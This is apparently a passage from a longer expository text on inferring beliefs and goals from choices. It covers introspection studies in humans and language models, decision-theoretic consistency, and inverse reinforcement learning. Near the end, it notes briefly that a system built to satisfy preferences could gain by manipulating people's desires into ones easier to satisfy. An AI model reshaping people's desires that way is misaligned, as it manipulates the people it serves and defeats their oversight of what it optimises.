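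People also believe they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The researchers detected no difference in emotional impact, but 86 percent of the students who had read the description said that it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only after reading the extract predicted almost the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on common ideas about what moves readers. Those who had read the description seemed to know no more about its effect on them than an outsider could have guessed.

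Nisbett and Wilson admit they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, but add that their own predictions were no better than participants' reports. They acknowledge that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that others may have been right that something else mattered more.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. One could develop this point by separating what a person wants from what caused her choice. A shopper may know that she wants good stockings, and which pair looked best to her, without knowing why it looked best. If so, the study is stronger evidence against people's explanations of their choices than against their knowledge of their preferences.

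### Answers that depend on the question

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people notice when they don't get what they chose. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately in only about 13 percent of cases. Many explained the choice they hadn't made, sometimes by citing features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. People who missed the swap may still have had a preference, but explanations that cited those features can't have come from it.

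Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had found a different problem in 1971. They asked people to choose between pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99 percent chance of winning $4, otherwise losing $1
- a 33 percent chance of winning $16, otherwise losing $2.

The two bets have almost equal average gains, $3.95 and $3.94. People chose between paired bets and also stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants (73 percent) put a higher price on the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The size of the prize seems to influence people more when they name a price than when they choose.

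These preference reversals violate transitivity. For example, a man might choose the safer bet over the risky one, but be willing to sell the safer bet for $4 and the risky one only for $6. He then prefers the safer bet to the risky one, the risky one to $5, and $5 to the safer one. He may be sincere both when he chooses and when he names his prices. Asking himself again doesn't tell him which answer to trust, because introspection produced both.

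*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) cites a similar reversal in judgements of two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately favoured the first, while people who compared them side by side preferred the second. A number of jobs is hard to evaluate on its own.

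### Orderly prices set by an arbitrary number

A consistency test can find the conflict in preference reversals, but it would not flag the arbitrary valuations that Ariely and his colleagues produced in an experiment. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase. The table gives the average price they stated for four of the products, grouped by the students' digits.

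| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with the highest digits would pay more than three times as much for the keyboard as students with the lowest. Yet every group would pay more on average for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the rare wine than for the average wine. Nearly all the individual students ranked these pairs the same way.

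The students may have known little about the products and taken the number as a hint, so the researchers switched to an unpleasant noise. After hearing it, 132 people said whether they would accept a particular sum, known as an anchor, to hear it again, and then stated the lowest payment they would accept. Those with an anchor of 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those with an anchor of 10 cents. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds. In a version with higher stakes, the anchor came from each person's social security number, which could not be a hint about the noise. People with numbers above the median still asked for $5.76 on average, compared with $3.55 for the rest.

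An auction didn't remove the effect either. Bids within each group of six to eight people converged towards a level that depended on the group's anchor. The winners earned an average of 59 cents per noise in the high-anchor groups and 8 cents in the low-anchor groups.

Ariely and colleagues explain the pattern with the example of a woman who has only a rough idea of what wine is worth to her. An average bottle might be worth anything from $5 to $30, and a rare one anything from $10 to $50. Someone asks if she would pay $25 for the average bottle, and she happens to say yes. To be consistent, she now has to value the rare bottle at more than $25. If she remembers all her choices and accepts transitivity, she will never violate it, but her prices will still depend on that first answer, which could easily have been no.

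Another experiment supports the idea that early answers have a lasting influence. In it, 44 people heard three similarly unpleasant noises, each paired with a different anchor. The anchors were 10, 50 and 90 cents, shown in either rising or falling order. For the last noise, people who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, and people who had started at 10 cents asked for 45, even though they had just seen the 90-cent anchor.

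This is the hardest case for inferring an agent's goals from its consistent choices. One participant's prices would look like those of someone with a stable dislike of noise. We can see that they are arbitrary only when we compare people who saw different anchors, or imagine the same person with a different social security number.

The anchor made no detectable difference when people ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. So a broader test that also asked people to price those annoyances might have exposed a conflict. The size of the effect is also in doubt, because in 2014 Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List reported that they had repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

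### Constructing preferences well or badly

Many psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) contrast this view with the assumption in economics that preferences already exist. They say most researchers take a middle position: people construct preferences when they are new to something and develop more stable ones with experience. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec go further and report cases in which people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even though they had sampled it.

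In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) uses this evidence to criticise Savage, who held that his axioms tell people how they ought to choose, so it doesn't matter that people often violate them. Shafer replies that Savage's argument relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. If people construct their preferences and probabilities as they analyse a decision, an expected utility calculation can't uncover preferences they already had. Shafer treats the calculation as an argument by analogy, comparing the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. He finds the analogy convincing in some cases but thinks other arguments are sometimes better.

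A woman choosing between two insurance policies may be in much the same position as a gambler. She knows roughly what each policy would pay and how likely she is to claim. If she is choosing between Oslo and Lisbon, she may not know what the outcomes would be like or how she would feel about them, and the utilities she writes down may be guesses.

One reply is that a preference can be constructed well or badly. If the woman had no preference about wine before someone asked, she can still taste both bottles, think about what else she could buy with the money, and check her answers against each other. That is a better way to set a price than starting from her social security number. The axioms can help her check her answers, but they can't be the only standard, because the anchored prices would satisfy them. She also needs to ask whether changing some irrelevant detail would have changed her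 answer. Introspection may be little help here, since people who have just been influenced by such a detail often deny it.

### Privileged access in language models

The same question arises for language models, the systems behind chatbots. They learn from large amounts of text in which people describe their own preferences and reasons, so a model can produce a plausible description of itself whether or not it reflects how the model chooses. To separate these cases, researchers look for privileged access, the ability to report something about oneself that an outsider with the same evidence could not work out. The readers of *Rabbit, Run* had no privileged access, by this standard, to the effect of the crib.

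The definitions differ over what the outsider may do. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) say that a model learns a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) require the model's method to be more reliable than any method available to a third party that uses no more computation. They want to exclude cases like a man who learns he has a fever by reading a thermometer that someone used on him while he slept. His report is accurate, and his temperature caused it, but anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

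The difference matters if M1 predicts its choice by silently making it. M2 might be unable to match the prediction, in which case M1 would pass Binder and colleagues' test. But a third party could give M1 the choice and see what it does, which should take no more computation. On a strict reading of Song and colleagues' definition, such a prediction is therefore not introspection. An observer would also learn no more about M1's preferences from the prediction than from the choice itself.

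Binder and colleagues trained models to answer questions about their own behaviour, such as whether they would pick the more wealth-seeking option in a given situation. They trained other models on the same facts about the first models, then tested both groups on new kinds of questions. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. The advantage disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that even without special training, models predict their own behaviour better than other models predict it.

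Song and colleagues got a negative result when they asked four models to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the setting was. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed.

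### Asking models about preferences they have learned

Predicting a choice is easier than knowing what drives it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, could report what drives their choices. The researchers had created the preferences themselves, so they could compare each model's report with its choices.

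The researchers made up 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. A character multiplied each attribute by its weight, added the results, and chose the option with the higher total. Suppose Macbeth's weights were −60 for ceiling height and 30 for natural light, and the other attributes were equal. A flat that scored 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.8 for natural light would total −30. A flat that scored 0.2 and 0.1 would total −9, so Macbeth would choose the second flat, which has a lower ceiling and less light.

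Each model then trained on 50 choices by each character, without ever seeing the weights. To find out what it had learned, the researchers gave it 50 new choices per character and fitted a logistic regression. In a standard model of this kind, the probability of choosing option A over option B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅))),

where dᵢ is the amount by which A exceeds B on attribute i, and the regression finds the weights wᵢ that best fit the choices. This is a way of rationalising choices with a utility function of a particular form. The weights it recovered correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had mostly learned the preferences.

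Finally, the researchers asked each model to imagine making a choice as Macbeth and to report how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without stating the choice. Each request started a new conversation, so the model could not infer the weights from its earlier choices. The correlation between the reported weights and those recovered from the model's choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not been trained on the characters' choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people like in a flat can't explain the result.

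With a correlation of 0.54, such reports account for only about 29 percent of the variation in the weights. When the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the 0.80 or so that Plunkett and colleagues cite as the highest found in people. The training also raised the correlations for new characters whose preferences the researchers had not set, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

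All of these preferences belong to characters. When GPT-4o chooses a flat for Macbeth, its choices may reflect what it has learned about Macbeth, much as a friend's would. The experiment shows that a model can describe weights that guide its choices, but it doesn't show that the model has those preferences when it isn't playing a character.

### Stored descriptions and shared mechanisms

Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training on the choices may also have disposed the models to report the right weights without examining how they choose. Similarly, a man who has heard all his life that he is thrifty can correctly say so without thinking about his spending.

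Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, praise the experiment's controls against guessing but note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring the decision as it happens. They hold that introspection in a strong sense requires both privileged access and a report that comes from a representation of the model's own state. For example, a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large would be accurate without needing any representation of itself.

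Singh and colleagues' own experiments concern other kinds of self-report. One group builds on *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey added patterns that represent a concept to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time under the best settings. Singh and colleagues added a condition that left the activations unchanged and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. The open models that had passed Lindsey's test often reported an injection in this condition too, and they could not reliably tell the two situations apart when offered both as answers. They may have detected only that something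 was unusual.

Later work on such interventions has mixed results. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an intervention and where the model locates it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) finds that the statements of eight open models carried no information about the interventions, although two models' confidence was slightly informative. One model gave the same answer, that nothing had changed, on all 94 trials with an intervention and all 96 without one.

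Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, 2026) returned to the invented characters to find out where accurate reports come from. They call a report faithful if it matches the model's choices and grounded if the process it describes causes the report. A report drawn from a stored description could be faithful without being grounded. They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a fixed model, on the characters' choices alone.

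The open model Qwen3-32B learned to choose by a set of preferences well before it could describe them accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind its choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never trained on a report. Two smaller models in the same family also learned to choose well, but their reports correlated negatively with their choices, a result that Atkinson and colleagues could not explain.

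A language model processes text through a series of layers. The researchers removed parts of the adapter and found that the version that reported its preferences accurately stored them five or six layers earlier than the version that didn't. They suggest that the preferences have to be stored early enough for the model to put them into words using the machinery it already has. In line with this, a 40-layer model reported its preferences much better when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

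They then trained 32 pairs of adapters on new characters. Both adapters in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much every part contributed to choosing and to reporting. They then measured how similar the two patterns were, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. They also took the parts that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tested the adapter on the other task. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

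This is evidence against the idea that accurate reports come entirely from a description stored separately from whatever drives the choices. It doesn't rule out a single stored description that produces both the reports and the choices. For example, the model might choose a flat by consulting something like "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings". The report would then still correctly describe what drives the choices, though it might not satisfy Singh and colleagues' stronger definition. The method also can't certify a particular model, because the two groups' scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which reaches the right answer through an unrelated process.

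### When report and choice agree

An observer learns more from agreement between an agent's report and its choice when their errors are independent than when they occur together. Suppose the report and the choice each match the agent's real preference between two options 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the two agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), and when they agree, they are right with probability 0.64/0.68, or about 94 percent. If their errors always occur together, the report and the choice always agree, but they are right only 80 percent of the time.

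Ideally, a report depends on the preference but not on the choice. Plunkett and colleagues came close to this by asking for choices and reports in separate conversations. In choice blindness experiments, by contrast, people's explanations depended on the photograph they were holding. When Johansson, Hall and colleagues later had people choose between the same faces again, those who had accepted a swapped photograph became more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected. An observer who saw only the explanation and the new choice would have found that they agreed.

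Anchors produce another kind of shared error. In the first noise experiment, after each stated price, the computer asked whether the person would listen for 5 cents less and for 5 cents more, and it asked them to reconsider if their answers didn't fit the price. The prices and answers therefore agreed closely, but both depended on the anchor. To detect this, an observer has to change the irrelevant detail and ask again, ideally before the agent has given any answer that it might try to be consistent with. A researcher can easily do this with a language model by restarting it from the same state with a different anchor, but not with one person, who can't forget the first question on request.

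Training can also put the same error into a model's reports and choices. Where GPT-4o learned the wrong weight for one of Macbeth's attributes, an accurate report would give that wrong weight. An observer needs the learned weight to predict the model's choices, but agreement between the report and the choices wouldn't prove that the model had learned what its trainers intended.

False beliefs have a similar effect. A man who wrongly thinks a herbal tea cures headaches will buy it and say he prefers it to aspirin. His report and his choice agree, and neither is a slip, but he wants the tea only to get rid of his headache. An observer who doesn't know what he believes about the tea could easily conclude that he likes the taste.

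## What must be assumed before choices reveal beliefs and goals

The man's purchase of tea reveals his goal only to an observer who knows his beliefs, and other inferences from choices need assumptions too. Choices alone can't settle which options count as the same, how to separate what an agent believes from what it values, or whether the agent tends to choose what it values, so the observer has to decide. Even then, the observer may wonder whether the resulting credences and utilities describe the agent or only summarise its behaviour.

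### Which options count as the same

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. He used cases like that of a dinner guest who declines the last apple in a basket because taking it would be rude, but takes one when the basket holds two. She seems to contradict herself by choosing nothing over an apple and then an apple over nothing, but both choices fit her aim of being polite.

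In another of Sen's cases, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she accepts. If the acquaintance had offered her a choice of tea or cocaine, she would have stayed at home. The extra option matters because it gives her information about the house. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain her behaviour by ranking outcomes instead of invitations. She likes tea in a drug-free house best, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine. She accepts the first invitation because she hopes the house is drug-free, and would decline the second because she would then be sure it isn't.

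Bossert and Suzumura handle the apple example by building the norm into the consistency test. They represent a norm as a list of forbidden choices, such as taking the last apple. A chosen option then has to be at least as good as every option the norm allowed, but not necessarily as good as the forbidden ones. Under this test, the guest's refusal of the last apple reveals nothing about whether she likes apples, so it can't conflict with her later choice.

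This answers Sen only if the observer knows the norm in advance. Bossert and Suzumura put almost no restrictions on what a norm can forbid, so an observer who had already seen the choices could invent a norm that forbids everything the agent declined. Any record of choices would then pass the consistency test.

The philosopher John Broome raised a similar worry about describing options more finely. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses his example of Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. Maurice denies that this is a cycle. Staying at home makes him look like a coward if he has turned down mountaineering, but not if he has turned down Rome, so he counts these as two different outcomes. His ranking is then

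1. staying at home instead of visiting Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home instead of going mountaineering.

Redescribing options as Maurice does would make anyone's choices consistent, however plausible his own reason sounds. If we describe each option together with the alternatives the agent turned down, no option ever appears in two different choices, so no two choices can conflict and transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of choice. Ana's purchases of apples, bananas and pears violated GARP, but they would satisfy it if an apple on Monday and an apple on Wednesday counted as different goods.

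Broome proposes two ways to prevent this. One is to treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The other is to let people describe outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between two outcomes when the difference gives them no good reason for a preference. Either way, Maurice satisfies transitivity if not wanting to look like a coward is a good reason to prefer one way of staying at home to the other, and violates it if not.

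Broome's limits require someone to judge whether particular preferences are reasonable. This conflicts with a common view, going back to David Hume, that no preference is irrational by itself and rationality requires only that preferences fit together. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates the view with Peter, who prefers a side dish of mouse droppings to one of carrots. Under the usual theory, he is not irrational unless he also prefers being healthy. Broome concludes that followers of Hume must either give up their view or accept that rationality permits any pattern of choices. Mamou disagrees, because he thinks decision theory presupposes a description that captures everything relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory should determine which descriptions do.

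An observer who wants to know what Maurice cares about, rather than whether he is rational, needs to know only whether he cares about the difference, not whether he has good reason to. The philosopher James Dreier suggests asking him whether he would rather stay at home having turned down Rome, or go mountaineering. Nobody could offer Maurice that choice, but if he prefers to stay at home, he does distinguish between the two ways of staying at home. Mamou objects that this test can give the wrong answer for someone else with the same cycle of preferences. In his example, Mauricette dislikes Rome only when she could have stayed at home, because the thought makes her homesick. She may not distinguish between ways of staying at home, so she could fail Dreier's test even though her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's.

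Changing the circumstances gives better evidence. Maurice's explanation implies that he would stay at home if he could turn down mountaineering without anyone finding out. If he still goes mountaineering, his explanation was wrong or incomplete. A redescription that makes no such prediction fits his choices only because it would fit any choices.

The same test applies to regret in the Allais gambles. Someone who picks Gamble 2 and wins nothing has given up a certain $500,000, while someone who picks Gamble 4 and wins nothing would probably have won nothing anyway. Suppose these are two different outcomes. As before, let $0 have utility 0, $500,000 utility u and $2,500,000 utility 1, and let winning nothing with regret have utility −r. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 now requires

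u > 0.1 + 0.89u − 0.01r,

which means u > (10 − r)/11. Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 still requires u < 10/11. If r is 0.2, a utility of 0.9 for $500,000 satisfies both conditions, and the Allais choices no longer violate expected utility.

Under Broome's limits, this defence succeeds only if it is rational to prefer winning nothing without regret to winning nothing with regret. Many people would call that preference rational because regret is unpleasant. But someone who thinks it foolish to regret a reasonable gamble would say that the choices still violate the axiom.

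We can check whether regret explains the choices. Suppose the gambles use Savage's 100 numbered tickets, and the organiser announces the winning ticket. A person who picked Gamble 4 and lost on ticket 1 then learns that Gamble 3 would have paid $500,000. If this regret is as bad as the regret in Gamble 2, preferring Gamble 4 requires u < (10 − r)/11, and the conflict returns. If regret fully explains the Allais pattern, the pattern should therefore disappear when people know they will hear the ticket number. The review of 81 experiments found that the pattern was most likely when people saw the gambles as lists of probabilities. This fits the prediction, but a table of tickets may change people's choices for other reasons.

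### Separating belief from value

A farmer is indifferent between a bet that pays $100 if there is a drought and a bet that pays $100 if there isn't. This implies that her credence in a drought is 0.5 only if the $100 is worth the same to her either way. But she needs money badly when her crops fail. If the $100 is worth three times as much to her in a drought, her credence in a drought is 0.25.

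No choice between bets could tell us which description is right. Let x₁ be the money she will have from a bet if there is a drought, and x₂ the money she will have from it if there isn't. For every bet,

0.5 · x₁ + 0.5 · x₂ = 0.25 · 2x₁ + 0.75 · (2/3)x₂.

On the left, her credence in each state is 0.5, and the utility of money is the same in both states. On the right, her credences are 0.25 in a drought and 0.75 otherwise, and the utility of x dollars is 2x in a drought and 2x/3 otherwise. Infinitely many other descriptions are possible, because an observer can choose any credences above 0 for both states, then adjust the utilities until the products of credence and utility match.

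Watching the farmer learn would not help us tell the two descriptions apart either. Suppose she hears a forecast that is twice as likely before a drought as before a normal year. On the first description, her odds on a drought rise from 1:1 to 2:1. On the second, they rise from 1:3 to 2:3, but money is worth three times as much to her in a drought, so she still bets as if the odds were 2:1.

Savage's theorem gives an agent exactly one credence function because it assumes state-independence, which has two parts. The first, which choices can test, is that the agent ranks outcomes the same way in every state. A man who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses when it rains, and sunglasses to an umbrella when it is sunny, violates it. The second is that each outcome also has the same utility in every state, and choices can't test that. The farmer prefers more money to less in any weather, so she satisfies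 the first part, but an observer who then assumes the second will be wrong about how likely she thinks a drought is.

Dekel and Lipman (2009), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, give a similar example and call the second part a normalisation. The observer chooses it rather than discovers it, as with the zero point of a temperature scale. But changing this normalisation changes the credences, whereas moving the zero point changes no other fact about the weather.

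Dekel and Lipman still think economists should keep the assumption that money is worth the same to an agent in every state. In their example, an agent's utility is the amount of money it receives, and its credences in two states are 1/4 and 3/4. The agent prefers a bet that pays 0 in the first state and 2 in the second to a sure payment of 1, because the bet pays 1.5 on average. An observer could explain the same choices with credences of 1/2 and 1/2 and money worth three times as much in the second state. The bet would then pay 1 on average, the same as the sure payment, but with more risk. A standard theorem says that people who don't like risk never prefer the riskier of two options with equal averages, and it would no longer hold for this agent. Dekel and Lipman would keep the first description even if a psychologist could measure utility directly and showed that the second was true.

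That is reasonable for predicting insurance and investment decisions, since both descriptions predict the same ones, but it is little help in finding out what the agent believes. The obvious way to find that out is to ask her. If the farmer says that her credence in a drought is 0.25 and we believe her, we can infer from her bets that money is worth three times as much to her in a drought. Her report could be wrong, but it at least comes from a source other than her bets.

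Beliefs about how the world works raise the same problem on a larger scale. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour determines an agent's world model, which includes what the agent values and how it thinks one thing affects another. Many world models can fit the same behaviour, so the paper derives bounds on what the agent might do when its circumstances change, given all the models that fit.

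### Does the agent choose what it values?

So far the observer has assumed that an agent picks the best option by its own standards, apart from occasional slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. A man who loses at chess every evening could then be trying to win but playing badly, or he could be skillfully losing on purpose.

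Armstrong and Mindermann use the vocabulary of inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. An agent's policy is what it would do in every situation. Its reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. Its planner turns a reward function into a policy, and so determines how well or badly the agent pursues the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can explain any policy if the observer chooses a suitable planner.

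The proof is that, for any policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Other explanations of a policy are less trivial. Each row of the table describes an agent that behaves exactly like a rational woman with reward function R.

| How the agent plans | What it values |
|---|---|
| Chooses whatever is best by its reward function | R |
| Chooses whatever is worst by its reward function | −R |
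| Ignores its reward function and follows her policy | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Doing whatever she would do |

The second agent always chooses the worst action according to −R, which is the best action according to R. It therefore passes every consistency test that the woman passes, although the two want opposite things. More data would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the agent's complete policy. If every reward function remains possible, anyone acting on the woman's behalf risks a loss at least half as large as the largest that any course of action could cause, whatever they do.

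When two theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Changing the sign of both the planner and the reward function adds only a few characters to the program, so the rational and anti-rational explanations are about equally simple.

The last two rows may be simpler than the true explanation. Any correct explanation contains enough information to produce the woman's policy, because one can run the planner on the reward function. A short program can turn that policy into either of those two rows, so no correct explanation can be much shorter than they are. A realistic account of a human also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad each mistake is. To describe the anchoring effect, for example, it would need to specify how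 much an irrelevant number raises her price for wine and for chocolate.

These results depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, the realistic explanation could be a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which simple operations, such as changing a sign, have short programs. Within such languages they prove that the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the true one, and that the last two rows are close to the simplest possible. They also argue that a realistic explanation is much more complex, but call this a conjecture. Even without the conjecture, simplicity cannot settle whether the woman wants R or its opposite.

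Most people would reject the anti-rational explanation immediately. Someone who always did the worst thing by their own standards would have to work out what was best to avoid it, and it is hard to see how such a person could come about. Armstrong and Mindermann don't claim that the explanation is plausible, but they point out that people who reject it are relying on assumptions about what rational behaviour looks like and which desires are likely, which they could not have learned by observing behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and think that people agree about one another's motives largely because they share them.

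A different response is to assume that wanting something just means reliably bringing it about. The first two rows would then describe the same agent in different words, and there would be nothing to find out. But this assumption about how minds relate to behaviour would have the awkward consequence that the man who loses every evening wants to lose.

### Adding other evidence

The way someone decides might reveal what they want, even if their behaviour can't. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds two kings. Combined with the cards on the table, they give her a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the last two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice has to fold or call, and she calls.

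She may want to win the money and have judged from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect her decision procedure might be able to tell which goal she has. She wants the money if she calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, and she wants to lose if she estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half.

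This requires the observer to know what each part of the procedure represents. Armstrong and Mindermann write the two procedures as short programs with labels that show this, but a human brain has no such labels. We could also watch Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. That would settle the matter for most people, but only because they assume that she wouldn't knowingly lose a hand she wants to win.

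Researchers who infer goals from behaviour usually assume something about how the agent plans. The most common assumption is noisy rationality, under which worse actions are less likely, as in the model of error that Choi and colleagues used. But people also make systematic mistakes, and researchers whose model treats a repeated mistake as unlikely will tend to infer that the person wanted the result. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes several attempts to do better, including models that allow for risk aversion or for people's tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to use data to learn how the agent plans before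 inferring the rewards, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

A wrong assumption about the available options can be just as harmful. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which mistakes about which options an agent had sometimes had catastrophic effects on the inferred rewards. An observer who didn't know that the dinner guest considered the last apple forbidden might make a milder error of this kind by concluding that she disliked apples.

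The choice of planner matters in practice when people can be manipulated. Suppose that a misleading advertisement gets a man to buy a watch. He may be rational and the advertisement gave him a desire for the watch, or his desires may be unchanged and the advertisement made him act against them. Both explanations fit his purchase. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system built to satisfy people's preferences could gain by using the first explanation, because it could then change people's desires into ones that are easier to satisfy.

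The sign problem also arises when researchers combine several people's judgements. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) models experts who compare pairs of behaviours, and gives each expert a trust score, which is positive if the expert tends to pick the better behaviour and negative if the expert tends to pick the worse. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, enough comparisons determine the rewards and the scores up to a common factor that may be negative. The observer therefore learns which experts agree with one another, but the data would be the same if every score and every reward had the opposite sign. Assuming that one particular expert is trustworthy fixes the sign for all of them.

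### What remains unknown when the planner is known

Even an observer who knows exactly how an agent plans can't always recover its rewards. Imagine a courier who goes from a depot to a bridge and from the bridge to a customer. She discounts the future, so a reward one step later is worth only 0.9 times as much to her. Here are two reward functions she might have:

- 10 points for reaching the customer, and nothing for anything else
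- 9 points for reaching the bridge from the depot, nothing for going on to the customer, −1 for each step she waits on the bridge, and −10 for turning back.

The direct route is worth 9 points under both, since the 10 points for delivery come one step late. Every possible route from the depot has the same total under both, so the two couriers always make the same choices, although one seems to care about deliveries and the other about bridges. If both were noisily rational, they would also make the same mistakes equally often.

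This is an example of potential shaping. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and let δ be the discount factor, which is 0.9 for the courier. Replacing the reward R for going from state s to state s′ by

R + δΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

never changes which actions are best. As the agent moves along, each amount that Φ adds on arrival is cancelled when the agent leaves. In the example, Φ is 10 for the bridge and 0 for the other places.

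A second kind of ambiguity comes from chance. Suppose a shortcut takes the courier to the customer's front door half the time and to the back door the other half. Rewards of 10 at each door have the same average as 20 at the front and 0 at the back, so she values the shortcut equally in both cases.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what different kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function. Their results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the agent behaves. The table gives three of these results.

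| What the observer knows | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Every action that is optimal in each state | Everything except which actions are best |
| How often a noisily rational agent takes each action | Potential shaping, and how rewards are spread over an action's possible results |
| The agent's ranking of all gambles over complete courses of events | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting point, the unit of measurement, and rewards for events that can't happen |

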